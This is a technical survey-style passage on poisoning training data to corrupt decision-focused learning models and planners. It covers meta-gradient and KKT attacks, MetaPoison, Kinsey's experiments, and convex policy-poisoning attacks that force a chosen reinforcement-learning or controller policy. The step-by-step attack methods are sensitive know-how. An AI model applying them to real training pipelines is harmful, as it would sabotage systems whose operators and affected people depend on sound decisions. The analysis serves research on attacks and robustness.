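Reverse mode starts from the attack loss and works backwards through the training steps. It carries a single vector with one entry per weight, so it takes much less computation when the attacker can change many numbers and there is only one loss. However, the backward pass needs the weights from every step. Training a network with a million weights for 100,000 steps would require storing 100 billion numbers, or about 400 gigabytes at four bytes each.

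A direct approach is even more wasteful, because general-purpose software stores the result of every elementary operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits. The paper's method, REPLAY, stores only a few checkpoints and reruns short stretches of training whenever the backward pass needs the weights in between. For 1,024 training steps and a branching factor of 2, it holds on the order of 20 states and does about 11 training runs' worth of computation. Training has to be deterministic so that reruns reproduce the same weights. The paper reports exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters.

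Even an exact meta-gradient can be useless if a tiny change in the set-up can greatly change the result of training. For this reason, when Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the values were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They got useful gradients by redesigning the training routine so that its outcome varied smoothly. Poison computed with those gradients reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Unlike a designer, an attacker usually can't change the victim's training routine, so they must either work with it as it is or prepare the poison on a smoother substitute, in which case it may not work on the victim's model.

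### When too few steps give the wrong direction

An attacker can save time and memory by following training for only a few steps, but the derivative may then have the wrong sign. For the earlier record (1, 2), with the weight starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight after one step is 0.4u, so its derivative with respect to u is +0.4. The derivative for the fully trained model is −2.

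| Training steps | Weight | Derivative of the weight with respect to u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.98 | +0.56 |
| 6 | 1.48 | +0.10 |
| 7 | 1.58 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 1.79 | −0.71 |
| 20 | 1.98 | −1.75 |
| 40 | 2.00 | −1.99 |

A larger feature makes the first training step bigger, so the weight is higher early in training, but the weight that finally fits the record is lower. The one-step derivative captures only the effect on training speed. An attacker who relied on it to get a smaller weight would lower the feature, which would raise the fully trained weight.

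The error in the derivative also grows before it shrinks, from 2 at the start to 2.56 after two or three steps. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur and colleagues, 2022) found that, for quadratic problems, a large learning rate gives faster convergence in the end, but the initial phase in which the derivative gets worse may be arbitrarily long. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) extends the analysis beyond quadratics. Its bound on the derivative's error after k steps includes a term proportional to both the distance between the starting weights and the solution and kρᵏ⁻¹, where ρ is a number below 1 that measures how quickly training converges. The factor k can make this term grow at first, but the term eventually shrinks because ρᵏ⁻¹ falls faster than k grows.

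Starting training closer to the trained weights reduces this problem. If the weight in the example starts at its trained value of 2, the derivative after one step is −0.4, which is too small but has the right sign. Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving the early steps out of the derivative also reduces the problem and saves memory, and that starting each run from the previous solution has a similar effect. Their proofs assume that every training step brings any two sets of weights closer together. This is not generally true of neural networks, so the results are only a guide for them.

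The example illustrates what can go wrong with a short look-ahead. It doesn't show why any particular attack failed, because real attacks involve many weights and records and may start from partly trained models.

### Avoiding the full training path

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, save memory by running training in reverse. The attacker trains the model and keeps only the final weights. The backward pass then recovers the earlier weights one step at a time by adding back the gradient that training subtracted, and accumulates the derivative at each step. They truncated training to between 60 and 200 steps, depending on the model, and optimised one poisoned record at a time with its label fixed.

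The reversal is approximate because undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker is trying to recover. The algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the one-record example, training moves the weight from 0 to 0.4, and reversing that step gives 0.08 instead of 0. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider reversal feasible for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Engstrom and colleagues disagree, saying that even simple stochastic gradient descent is not reversible and that reversing training causes numerical precision problems. The error may be tolerable with small steps, but it can accumulate over a long run.

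Influence functions avoid the training path altogether. They apply to the learner the same implicit differentiation that Kinsey applies to the planner. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient G is zero, and it must remain zero when the data change slightly. This gives

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∂G/∂ε.

In the one-record example, H is 2 and ∂G/∂u is 4, so the formula gives −2 directly. The meta-gradient recursion leads to the same formula if training has converged and dwₜ/dε has stopped changing, so the two methods should give the same derivative on a well-behaved problem.

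Computing and inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights and memory proportional to the square of that number. For 10,000 weights, H has 100 million entries. Attackers can avoid building H by solving a linear system iteratively, using only products of H with a vector. But the formula still requires training to reach a minimum accurately, which Muñoz-González and colleagues consider too demanding for deep networks.

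Koh and colleagues used influence functions to attack linear classifiers and found a way to compute fewer gradients. Their proof covers two common kinds of two-class model, support vector machines and logistic regression. If the permitted records in each class form a convex set, any weights an attacker can produce by adding records can also be produced by adding copies of two distinct records, one in each class. The attacker then has to optimise only two records instead of hundreds. An attacker who can only shift existing records, like Kinsey's, cannot use this shortcut.

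Koh and colleagues also developed the KKT attack. The attacker first chooses "decoy" weights that would make the model perform badly, then looks for poisoned records that make the training gradient zero at those weights. If the training loss is strictly convex, a zero gradient means training will end at those weights. While searching for these records, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model or differentiate the result of training. In one comparison on a spam filter, the KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while their influence attack took 286 minutes, even with a graphics processor.

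For a planner, the attacker could choose decoy weights that lead to the target decision, and would only need to run the planner to check them. In the two-site example, a slope of 1.6 gives site 1 a predicted value of 4.8, so the company chooses site 2. The attacker can find the data change that produces this slope by setting the training gradient to zero at 1.6, which gives an increase of about 0.565 in every feature. This avoids the zero gradients of a linear planner, but the attack budget may be too small to produce the chosen weights. The method also loses its guarantee when the training loss is not convex, because training may not end at the chosen weights even if the gradient there is zero.

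### MetaPoison: averaging over many models

The methods described so far aim for an accurate derivative of one training run. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, argue that this is the wrong goal for attacks on neural networks, because the attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which it will process the data, and poison fitted closely to one network may fail on another.

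MetaPoison keeps 24 copies of the network, each at a different stage of training. To update the poison, the attacker trains each copy for two steps on the poisoned data and measures the attack loss. The attacker then averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average through the two steps, and adjusts the poison. After each update, every copy trains for one more epoch, a full pass through the data. A copy that reaches the end of its training starts again with new random weights. After 60 updates, the poison has worked on networks at every stage of training and from many starting points.

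The tests suggest that the variety of models matters more than how far ahead the method looks. Poison made with a single model was ineffective, and the success rate rose with the number of models up to about 24, then levelled off. Restarting the models with new weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Looking one step ahead produced worse poison, but two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve was only slightly better. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on a graphics processor.

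The two-step look ahead did not accurately predict the result of full training. On average, two steps of training on the finished poison did not make a network misclassify the target image, but full training did. Each step gave a small push in a useful direction, and the pushes added up. In the one-record example, by contrast, the first few steps from zero push the wrong way. Many of MetaPoison's staggered copies are well past this early phase, which may be part of why such a short look ahead was enough.

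That success was with image classifiers. When Kinsey used the method to poison the simple joint model, it had little effect. That model has no planner, so the chain rule has one fewer factor and the attacker does not need the KKT conditions.

### Why decision-focused models need second derivatives

For a decision-focused model, the chain rule has the same four factors as for a two-stage model. The difference is inside dw*/dε, because training now runs through the planner. If Jᵢ is the planner's derivative dx*/dθ̂ at training record i, the training gradient is

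G = −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(x*ᵢ, θᵢ)ᵀ Jᵢ (dθ̂ᵢ/dw).

The victim needs each Jᵢ to train the model. The attacker has to differentiate G again, with respect to both the weights and the poison. By the product rule, the result includes dJᵢ/dθ̂ᵢ, which is the planner's second derivative. Each Jᵢ is the solution of a linear system, so the attacker has to differentiate that solution for every record at every training step.

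In the planner with two options, this second derivative is zero almost everywhere. A small increase in θ₁ raises x₁ by half as much when the budget binds and by the full amount when it does not. The rate is constant on each side of the boundary between these cases and jumps at the boundary, but an ordinary derivative does not capture the jump. Poison that moves a training record across the boundary can therefore change the course of training abruptly, and the attacker cannot foresee this from the meta-gradient. A record whose decision is at a corner, so that Jᵢ is zero, adds nothing to the training gradient until its prediction moves far enough for the decision to change.

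When the model also predicts the planner's quadratic term, as in Kinsey's portfolio problem, the second derivatives are nonzero and may be very large. Suppose a planner maximises θx − ½qx² and the model predicts both θ and the risk penalty q. The best decision is θ/q. Its first derivative with respect to q is −θ/q², which is −100θ at q = 0.1, and its second is 2θ/q³, which is 2,000θ. A small error in q therefore changes the second derivative far more than it changes the decision. In a real portfolio, constraints on x would limit this effect, but only where they bind.

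The meta-gradient recursion multiplies such quantities together over many steps. Kinsey reports that any instability or loss of precision in the learner's gradient gets worse in the meta-gradient, and that gradients often explode or vanish. The recursion also takes a lot of computing time. With 25,000 planning problems per training run, as in the earlier example, 50 updates of the poison would require solving 1.25 million problems, each with its first and second derivatives.

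## Do these attacks work against two-stage and decision-focused models?

Poison that Kinsey prepared for a two-stage model lowered that model's utility and often that of a decision-focused model too. Poison prepared directly for a decision-focused model worked only in some settings and took a prohibitive amount of computation. The MetaPoison method, which had worked well against image classifiers, had almost no effect.

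These results come from a single set of experiments, which *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* and the dissertation both report.

### The three test problems

The synthetic problem uses the utility θᵀx − ½xᵀQx, with a limit on the size of x and random linear constraints. Kinsey drew the features from a normal distribution, computed the labels θ from them with a little noise, and trained a simple neural network to predict θ. The small data sets had 250 training records and the large ones 750. In one series of runs, Kinsey varied the number of constraints, and each larger set included all the smaller ones.

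The portfolio problem uses real prices for 50 companies in the S&P 500 index over 500 time steps, from a data set covering 2004 to 2017. For each stock, the model predicts the next return and a list of 32 numbers. The similarity between two stocks' lists serves as their predicted covariance. The attacker changes the raw prices, which alters both the features and the labels. A single price affects the covariance labels of about ten earlier records, because Kinsey computes the true covariances from the next ten returns.

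In the matching problem, the planner pairs up scientific papers from Cora, a data set of 2,708 papers and the citations between them. Each paper has 1,433 features recording whether particular keywords occur in it, and the model uses them to predict which papers are linked by a citation. Kinsey split the citation graph into 27 subgraphs with 50 papers on each side. The planner gives every possible pair a probability of being matched, and the probabilities for each paper must add up to 1. It therefore has 2,500 decision variables, compared with 50 in the portfolio problem. The utility rewards matches between papers that really are linked and subtracts a quadratic penalty. The attacker changes the keyword features, and the formulation allows fractional changes even though a keyword is either in a paper or not.

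All results are averages over five random seeds. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the attack's starting point and, in the synthetic problem, the data.

### What each attack achieved

Kinsey plots the utilities after each attack and describes the patterns in words, without stating the size of the drops.

| Poison prepared for | Synthetic problem | Portfolio | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
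| Simple joint model, with MetaPoison | Minimal effect on that model; inconsistent effect on the others | Slight effect on that model; none on the others | Slight effect on that model; none on the others |
| Two-stage model | Much stronger effect, which transferred to the decision-focused model | Often transferred, but inconsistently | Could transfer effectively |
| Decision-focused model | Good attacks in some settings, but unreliable | Larger average effect than on the two-stage model, from a better starting point | Larger effect than on the two-stage model, from a better starting point |

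Kinsey suggests that MetaPoison failed because planning problems differ from image recognition and the networks were much simpler. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Kinsey used MetaPoison only against the simple joint model and the full training run only against the other two. MetaPoison might have done better against a two-stage model. The simple joint model may also be a poor stand-in, since it never estimates θ, but that would not explain why the poison hardly affected the simple joint model itself.

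The most useful result for an attacker was transfer, which means that poison made for one model can also work against another. An attacker can prepare poison on a two-stage model and use it against a decision-focused one, avoiding the second derivatives that make the direct attack require so much computation. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already found that poisoned training examples could carry over between learning algorithms in systems without a planner.

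In the synthetic problem, attacks should transfer between two-stage and decision-focused models when no constraint binds. Regret is then a weighted squared prediction error, which decision-focused training minimises. Two-stage training minimises the same squared errors with equal weights, so the two models solve nearly the same regression problem. Binding constraints make the two training losses less alike. The synthetic problem is therefore a fairly easy test of transfer if its constraints rarely bind.

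Transfer was less consistent on the harder portfolio problem. Kinsey attributes this to the problem's complexity, including the conversion of raw prices into features. *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* claims without qualification in its abstract that two-stage poison transfers effectively, but the portfolio results only support the claim that it often does.

### Why extra constraints had no consistent effect

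The strength of the attack on the two-stage model depended on the planner's constraints, but Kinsey found no simple trend as the number of constraints grew. Adding constraints does not necessarily protect the decision, even though it can leave the planner fewer wrong decisions to choose from.

Without its budget, the earlier planner with two options only requires each x to lie between 0 and 1. If the true values are (0.8, 0.6) and poison raises the predictions to (0.9, 0.7), the planner chooses (0.9, 0.7) instead of (0.8, 0.6), which gives a regret of 0.01. With the budget, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, both sets of values lead to the same split, so the regret is zero.

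The same constraint can also create regret. If the true values are (3, 2) and the poisoned predictions are (2, 3), a planner without the constraint chooses (1, 1) whether it uses the true values or the predictions, so the poison does no harm. With the constraint, the planner has to choose between the two options. It should put everything into the first, but the poisoned predictions lead it to choose the second, which gives a regret of 1.

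A new constraint can therefore hide or expose a prediction error, depending on where the true and predicted values lie. Kinsey generated the constraints at random, so there was no reason to expect either effect to dominate.

### A better model has more to lose

On the portfolio and matching problems, the direct attack lowered the decision-focused model's utility more than the corresponding attack lowered the two-stage model's. The decision-focused model therefore looks more vulnerable, but it also started from a higher utility.

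| Utility before any attack | Two-stage model | Decision-focused model |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | −0.65 to −0.32 | −0.094 to −0.005 |
| Matching | 2.37 to 2.90 | 2.65 to 4.59 |

Kinsey thinks this higher utility before the attack probably explains most of the difference. A decision-focused portfolio model at the bottom of its range could lose 0.22 in utility and still do better than the best unattacked two-stage model. A designer choosing between the two should compare their utilities after the attack, because the model with the larger drop may still make better decisions.

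The matching figures are harder to interpret. Before any attack, the ranges for two-stage and decision-focused models overlap, so some decision-focused models were no better than some two-stage models. The decision-focused results also vary by almost 2 before any attack, so an average over five seeds is a rough measure of the damage.

Utility in the portfolio problem includes the risk penalty as well as the return, so it can fall without the fund losing money. A portfolio of large stocks seldom gains or loses more than a few per cent in a day or a week. If Kinsey measured returns as fractions, a difference of 0.3 in utility must come mostly from the risk penalty. An attack that lowered utility by that much would then mainly have made the portfolio less diversified.

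### Larger budgets sometimes gave weaker attacks

When Kinsey let the attacker make larger changes to the data, the poisoning often did less damage. This happened on both the portfolio and matching problems, most noticeably in attacks on decision-focused models.

The best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget could reuse the poison found with a smaller one. With five seeds, an occasional reversal could be due to chance, but Kinsey saw the pattern repeatedly and takes this as a sign that good attacks are hard to find by gradient descent.

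The earlier example of a company choosing between two sites shows how the search can fail. In that example, the attacker adds the same amount ε to every training feature and succeeds if the predicted value of site 1 falls below 5.

The prediction falls steadily as ε rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the range the budget allows. Gradient descent therefore reaches ε = 0.5 from any starting point. This lowers the prediction to 4.92, and the attack succeeds.

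With a budget of 2, the best attack is ε = 2, which lowers the prediction to 3.12. But the prediction now has a peak inside the permitted range, at ε ≈ −1.45. If the search starts to the left of the peak, it goes downhill to ε = −2, where the prediction is 6, the same as on clean data, so the company still chooses site 1. This happens about one time in seven if the attacker picks the starting point at random from the whole range. The attack always worked with the smaller budget because the permitted range excluded the region to the left of the peak.

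Real attacks change hundreds or thousands of values, so there may be many such traps. A larger budget also makes it easier to produce poison that depends on peculiarities of the attacker's own training runs, such as their random initial weights. The victim's training will not share these, so the poison may work on the attacker's model but not on the victim's.

An attacker can avoid the simplest version of this problem by starting the search from the best poison found with the smaller budget and keeping it if the search finds nothing better.

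### Hard to attack is not the same as robust

A model is robust to a given budget if no poison within that budget can seriously harm it. A gradient search that finds no harmful poison does not prove that the model is robust, because the search may have missed it. The weak attacks at large budgets show that this search missed more harmful poison.

Poison made for a two-stage model provides another check on direct attacks against the decision-focused model, because an attacker with the same budget could use either. If the transferred poison does more harm, the direct attack has missed a better solution, which can happen because its gradients are unstable. The difficulty of attacking the model directly then comes from the attack method and gives the model no real protection.

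Earlier attacks on image classifiers similarly understated how much poisoning could reduce overall accuracy. The best of them barely reduced it, but Engstrom and colleagues then found a much stronger attack. They also smoothed the victim's training, so the results are not entirely comparable.

Engstrom and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute and indicates whether gradients are likely to help. The tester trains one model on the original data, one on data with a small random change, and one on data with twice that change. The score is close to 1 if most of the weights move in the same direction at both steps, and falls towards −1 if they tend to reverse direction. The check doesn't compute a meta-gradient, so numerical errors in that calculation cannot distort it. Standard training routines scored poorly, and routines with better scores were easier to attack with gradients.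 If a decision-focused model scored low, a failed gradient attack would be weak evidence that the model is robust.

A linear planner can still be vulnerable even though it usually gives the attacker no gradient. A change in the prediction that is too small to alter the decision still alters the margin by which that decision beats its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much each training record affects this margin. For a linear predictor trained on squared error, the effect is the product of how badly the model fits the record in the direction that separates the decision from a neighbour and how closely the record's features align with those of the case to be decided. Zhang and colleagues developed the calculation to protect decisions from bad data, but an attacker could use it to choose which records to alter.

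To prove robustness, a defender needs an upper limit on the damage that any permitted poison could do. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) works towards this for a simple classifier by rewriting the attack so that a global optimisation solver can handle it. Unlike gradient descent, a global solver tracks how much better an undiscovered solution could be. The paper's attacker maximises the classifier's loss on clean training data, and the setup has no planner. Adding a planner, or replacing the classifier with a neural network, would make the problem much harder to solve globally.

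### Did any attack force a particular decision?

Kinsey describes no runs in which the attacker tried to make the planner choose a specific decision set in advance. The formulation allows this aim, but the experiments measure success only by how far the learner's utility falls. They therefore show that poison computed through the planner can make decisions worse, but not whether an attacker could control which decision the planner makes.

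The runs also don't show how much the attacker gained by computing the poison through the planner. Kinsey compares the three attacks with one another, but not with random changes of the same size or with poison designed only to increase prediction error. Some of the lost utility could therefore come simply from training on worse data. This matters most for the synthetic problem, where prediction error and regret are closely related.

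The attacker had considerable advantages because it knew the training data and how the learner worked, and it could change every record. The networks were small, and the matching problem had only 27 subgraphs in total. In the synthetic runs, each seed changed the data, the network's initial weights and the attack's starting point together, so readers can't tell from the averages whether a weak result came from data that are hard to poison or from an unlucky search.

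### Farhat's comparison of ten decision-focused methods

Kinsey tested one form of decision-focused learning. Farhat's benchmark covers ten forms and a two-stage baseline, but its attacks are the test-time kind described earlier and move every input feature by 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15.

The tests covered three problems, each in two versions. In the knapsack problem, the planner chooses among 48 half-hour periods using data from the Irish electricity market. The portfolio problem uses synthetic returns. In the shortest-path problem, a neural network predicts from a map from the video game *Warcraft* how difficult each square is to cross, and the planner finds the route with the lowest total difficulty. Farhat trained each model ten times.

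Two methods, DBB and IMLE, kept their decisions relatively stable in five of the six versions. Both estimate the planner's gradient by solving the planning problem again with altered predictions. SPO, the method based on Elmachtoub and Grigas's training loss, was among the most stable on the *Warcraft* maps. On the knapsack problem, it was stable under attacks on prediction error but not under attacks on regret. The two-stage model was among the most stable on the larger knapsack, but Farhat tested it only against attacks on prediction error because it had no decision loss from which to compute attacks on regret.

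Farhat suggests that a model is more robust when its good decisions come from accurate predictions, as they generally did on the portfolio and *Warcraft* problems. On the knapsack problem, many models made good decisions from predictions far from the true values, and they were more vulnerable. MAP, the method with the largest prediction errors on *Warcraft*, was also the one the attacks affected most.

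The benchmark's rankings are hard to interpret for two reasons. Farhat counts a model as robust if its results change little under attack, so a model that makes bad decisions from the start can score well by continuing to make them. The regret attacks also rely on each model's own approximate gradient, so they are weak when the approximation is poor. Farhat explains that the knapsack models with the highest initial regret withstood these attacks best because they had "a worse sense of where the optimal solution is". The gradient of such a model is a poor guide for the attacker, but input changes chosen another way might still do serious damage.

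How much of this applies to poisoning? For small changes, the effect of a test-time attack on the decision is

(dx*/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/du),

and the effect of poison is

(dx*/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/dw*) · (dw*/dε).

The effects of test-time attacks and poisoning both depend on dx*/dθ̂, the planner's response to a changed prediction. A case with a wide decision margin should therefore be harder to change with either attack, and Farhat's results are informative about that part. But a test-time attack doesn't change the weights, so it can't measure dw*/dε, how the trained weights change when the training data change. That factor depends on the training method, which is what differs between the ten decision-focused models, so the most stable method in the benchmark could still be easy to poison.

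In a survey of earlier work, Kinsey describes research that found a trade-off between resistance to test-time attacks and resistance to backdoors planted during training. That research studied other kinds of models, and no one appears to have tested whether the trade-off exists for decision-focused models.

### Follow-up work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the poisoning experiments by October 2026. Farhat cites them as showing that decision-focused models can be poisoned effectively, but doesn't mention how unreliable the direct attacks were. The closest work in subject is by Zhang and colleagues, who study how corrupted training labels affect a planner's decisions. In their theory, some labels shift by a fixed amount towards a boundary where the best decision changes. No attacker chooses those shifts by optimisation, so the work doesn't test whether the earlier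 attacks succeed.

Kinsey concluded in 2024 that the direct approach is "likely not feasible against real world models", though related methods might be. One suggestion is to adapt MetaPoison, although it performed poorly against the simple joint model. Another is Witches' Brew, which alters the training data so that the victim's ordinary training steps also lower the attacker's loss. The attacker could also train a generative model to produce poisoned records instead of solving the attack problem by gradient descent for each new data set.

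## When can an attacker force a chosen plan with certainty?

Kinsey's gradient search can miss the best poison. For some simpler planning systems, the attacker can instead calculate exactly the smallest change to the data that works, and know in advance that the planner will adopt the chosen plan. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* for a system that plans from a table of logged experience, and obtained a similar but more restricted result for a standard controller. In both cases, the attacker changes only the recorded rewards.

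### Planning from a log

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. A policy π assigns an action to every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount γ is below 1.

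The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. This is the Bellman equation. The best policy takes the action with the largest Q in every state.

The victim doesn't know R or P, but has a log of past steps (s, a, r, s′). It estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times in the log that taking action a in state s led to s′, and each reward as the average recorded for that state and action. It then solves the Bellman equation as if these estimates were exact, no matter how few records each one is based on. This approach is called certainty equivalence.

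Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In state A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Right" gives no reward and leads to state B, where the only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The log contains ten records of "left", one of "right" and one from B. The planner calculates a value of 1 for "left" and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for "right", so it chooses "right".

An attacker who wants "left" to win by 0.1 has to shift the difference between the two values by 0.9. Any of these changes is enough by itself:

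| Change to the log | Total change in rewards |
|---|---|
| Lower the single "right" reward from 0 to −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lower the single reward in B from 2 to 1 | 1 |
| Raise all ten "left" rewards from 1 to 1.9 | 9 |

Because the planner discounts the reward in B, the attacker has to move it a little further than the "right" reward. Raising "left" takes ten times as much change to the data as lowering "right" because the attacker has to move the average of ten records.

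### Why the cheapest attack is easy to find

Let r⁰ be the recorded rewards, r the poisoned ones and π† the target policy. Ma and colleagues write the attack as

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ over r,

where R̂(s, a) is the average of the poisoned rewards recorded for s and a,

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)),

and Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

The averages are linear in the rewards, and the estimated transition probabilities P̂ are fixed because the attacker doesn't alter any next states. The maximum in the Bellman equation would normally make the problem harder, but the last condition makes the target action the best one in every state, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's value. All the constraints are then linear. The objective is a norm, which is convex, so the whole problem is convex and has no inferior local optima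 like those where Kinsey's search can get stuck. Standard software can find the global optimum.

The margin ε makes the target policy the only optimal one. It also ensures that there is a smallest change to the data that succeeds. If the target only had to beat every other policy by some positive amount, the attacker could always make a successful change slightly smaller.

Solving a convex problem can also show that an attack is impossible. With ε set to zero, the solution gives the smallest total change that makes the target tie with its closest rival. In the example that change is 0.8, so an attacker who can change the rewards by less than 0.8 in total cannot make the planner choose "left".

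The formulation requires a target action for every state. An attacker who wants a robot to take a certain road may not care what it would do elsewhere, but leaving the actions elsewhere unspecified brings the maximum back into the problem. The attacker could then solve one convex problem for each way of specifying those actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states without a target action.

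### Any policy is possible at a price

Ma and colleagues prove that the attack is feasible for every target policy if every state-action pair appears in the log at least once. Their proof constructs an attack that replaces the reward for every target action with (1 − γ)ε and every other reward with −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these rewards are 0.01 and −0.09. Target actions then have a value of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1, and all other actions have a value of −0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

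This poison discards all the original rewards, so any check on the data would probably expose it. The theorem places no limit on how much the attacker may change. If there is a limit, the attacker can force the target only if the smallest change that forces it is within that limit.

The paper also gives bounds on that cost. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the attacker must improve the target action's value relative to the best alternative, including the margin ε. If the log has T records, and the least-recorded state and action have n of them, then

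½(1 − γ) Δ n^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ T^(1/α).

The number α sets how the attacker measures the size of an attack. Setting α = 1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, α = 2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and α = ∞ counts only the largest change. In the two-state example, Δ is 0.9, n is 1 and T is 12, so for α = 1 the bounds on the attack size needed are 0.045 and 10.26. The true value, 0.9, lies between them, but the range is too wide to be of much use. The bounds are more useful for showing that the size needed is at most proportional to Δ, so small changes are enough to force a target policy that is nearly optimal on the clean data.

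### Where data are thin

To move an average of n records by an amount d, the attacker must change the records by a total of nd. Actions with few records therefore need the smallest total change, and a log of normal operations usually has few records of the actions its operators avoid. Suppose the example's log had ten records of "right" and only one of "left". The attacker could then make the planner choose "left" by raising the reward in that one record by 0.9.

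This advantage depends on how the attacker measures cost. With α = 2, moving the average of n records by d has a cost of √n × d, so extra records give less protection. The lowest-cost attack on the original example then lowers the "right" reward by 0.47 and the reward in B by 0.42, and raises each "left" reward by 0.05, at a cost of 0.65.

With α = ∞, the number of records doesn't matter. The attacker moves each of the twelve rewards by 0.31 in whichever direction helps, and ten thousand records of "left" would not require a larger change. This case is closest to Kinsey's formulation, where the attacker may change every record up to a fixed limit. Collecting more data protects against attackers who pay for each change, such as someone bribing individual contributors, but does little against one who can shift an entire database slightly.

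### Experiments on small worlds

Ma and colleagues first tested the attack in a world with two states, where staying put earned a reward of 1, moving to the other state earned 0, and the discount factor was 0.9. On clean data the planner always stayed. The attacker wanted it to always move, preferring that action by a margin of 1. The optimal poison swapped the rewards in all four records, a change of size 2 when measured with α = 2.

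They then tested two grid worlds with a margin of 0.1 and a log containing one record for each state and action. In the first, the planner normally avoided cells that carried a penalty of 10 for entering, and the attacker wanted it to take a shorter route through them. In the second, it normally went to a nearby goal worth 1, and the attacker wanted it to go to a more distant goal worth 2. The poisoned planner followed the attacker's route in both worlds.

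| Victim | Cost with α = 2 (size of the clean rewards) | Cost with α = 1 (size of the clean rewards) | Rewards changed with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 2.64 (21.61) | 3.27 (105) | 1 |
| Second grid | 0.38 (11.09) | 1.05 (121) | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle (described below) | 0.73 (112.94) | 5.44 (2,088.57) | 10 of 400 |

An optimal attack can work indirectly. In the first grid, the attacker changed one reward at the goal and none along either route to it. The agent stays at the goal forever once it arrives, and on clean data it earns nothing more there. The poison added 3.27 to the reward for trying to go up from the goal, so the agent could collect that reward endlessly. This made arriving sooner so valuable that the planner accepted the two low-reward cells on the shorter route.

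A defender who looked only for large numbers of altered records would miss this attack, but one who knew that the agent should receive no reward after reaching the goal would find it immediately. The attack minimises the size of the change and does not require the altered rewards to be plausible.

### The linear quadratic regulator

The paper's other victim is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states, such as vehicles. The state s is a list of numbers, for instance a position and a velocity, and the action a is a force. The state changes according to

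s′ = As + Ba + random noise,

where A and B are now matrices. The controller minimises the discounted sum of a loss,

½sᵀMs + qᵀs + ½aᵀNa + c,

where M and N are matrices, q is a vector and c is a constant. (Ma and colleagues print the loss without the second ½, which doesn't match their formula for the optimal policy. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) The victim estimates A and B from recorded movements, fits M, N, q and c to the recorded rewards, and computes the best policy for those estimates. This policy always has the linear form a = Ks + k.

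The equations for the optimal K contain a matrix inverse and products of unknown matrices, so the attack at first looks far from convex. But the attacker already knows which K the victim should learn. Putting the target K† into the equations and multiplying out the inverse gives

(N + γBᵀXB)K† = −γBᵀXA,

X = γAᵀX(A + BK†) + M,

where X is a matrix that measures the future cost of each state. Everything except X, M and N is now a known constant, so both equations are linear in the unknowns. Fixing the target simplifies this problem for the same reason that it removed the maximum from the Bellman equation.

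The victim also requires M and N to satisfy certain positivity conditions, which makes fitting them a constrained optimisation problem. Ma and colleagues avoid this by looking only for poison whose unconstrained fit already satisfies the conditions. The resulting problem is convex, and its solution works on the real victim, but it may miss poison that changes the data less. For example, minimising (a + 3)² subject to a ≥ 0 gives a = 0. The unconstrained fit gives −3, which breaks the condition, so their method would reject data that lead the victim to 0.

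The attacker also has less choice of target than in the tabular case. The target must be a linear policy that is optimal for some loss of the required form. The attacker guarantees this by choosing a loss that describes the desired behaviour and solving the control problem for that loss, using the victim's estimates of A and B.

In the experiment, a simulated vehicle started at position (1, 1), and the clean policy drove it to the origin. The attacker wanted it to stop at (0, 1) instead. The log had 400 steps taken with random forces. With α = 2, the poison changed the log's rewards by 0.73 in total, about 0.6% of their original size, and the learned policy matched the target policy to every printed digit. The matrix K, which determines how the vehicle responds to its position and speed, barely changed, but the constant force k went from nearly zero to (−0.01, 1.35). The vehicle still drove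 normally, but to a different place, so a test of its handling might not reveal the attack.

### When the attacker changes transitions

Ma and colleagues' attacker does not change the recorded next states, but in some applications those are easier to falsify than the rewards. In stock control, for example, changes in supply and demand directly affect the next state. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study attackers who change either the rewards or the transitions of the environment in which an agent plans, in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They note that their results also apply to an agent that estimates the environment from a poisoned log.

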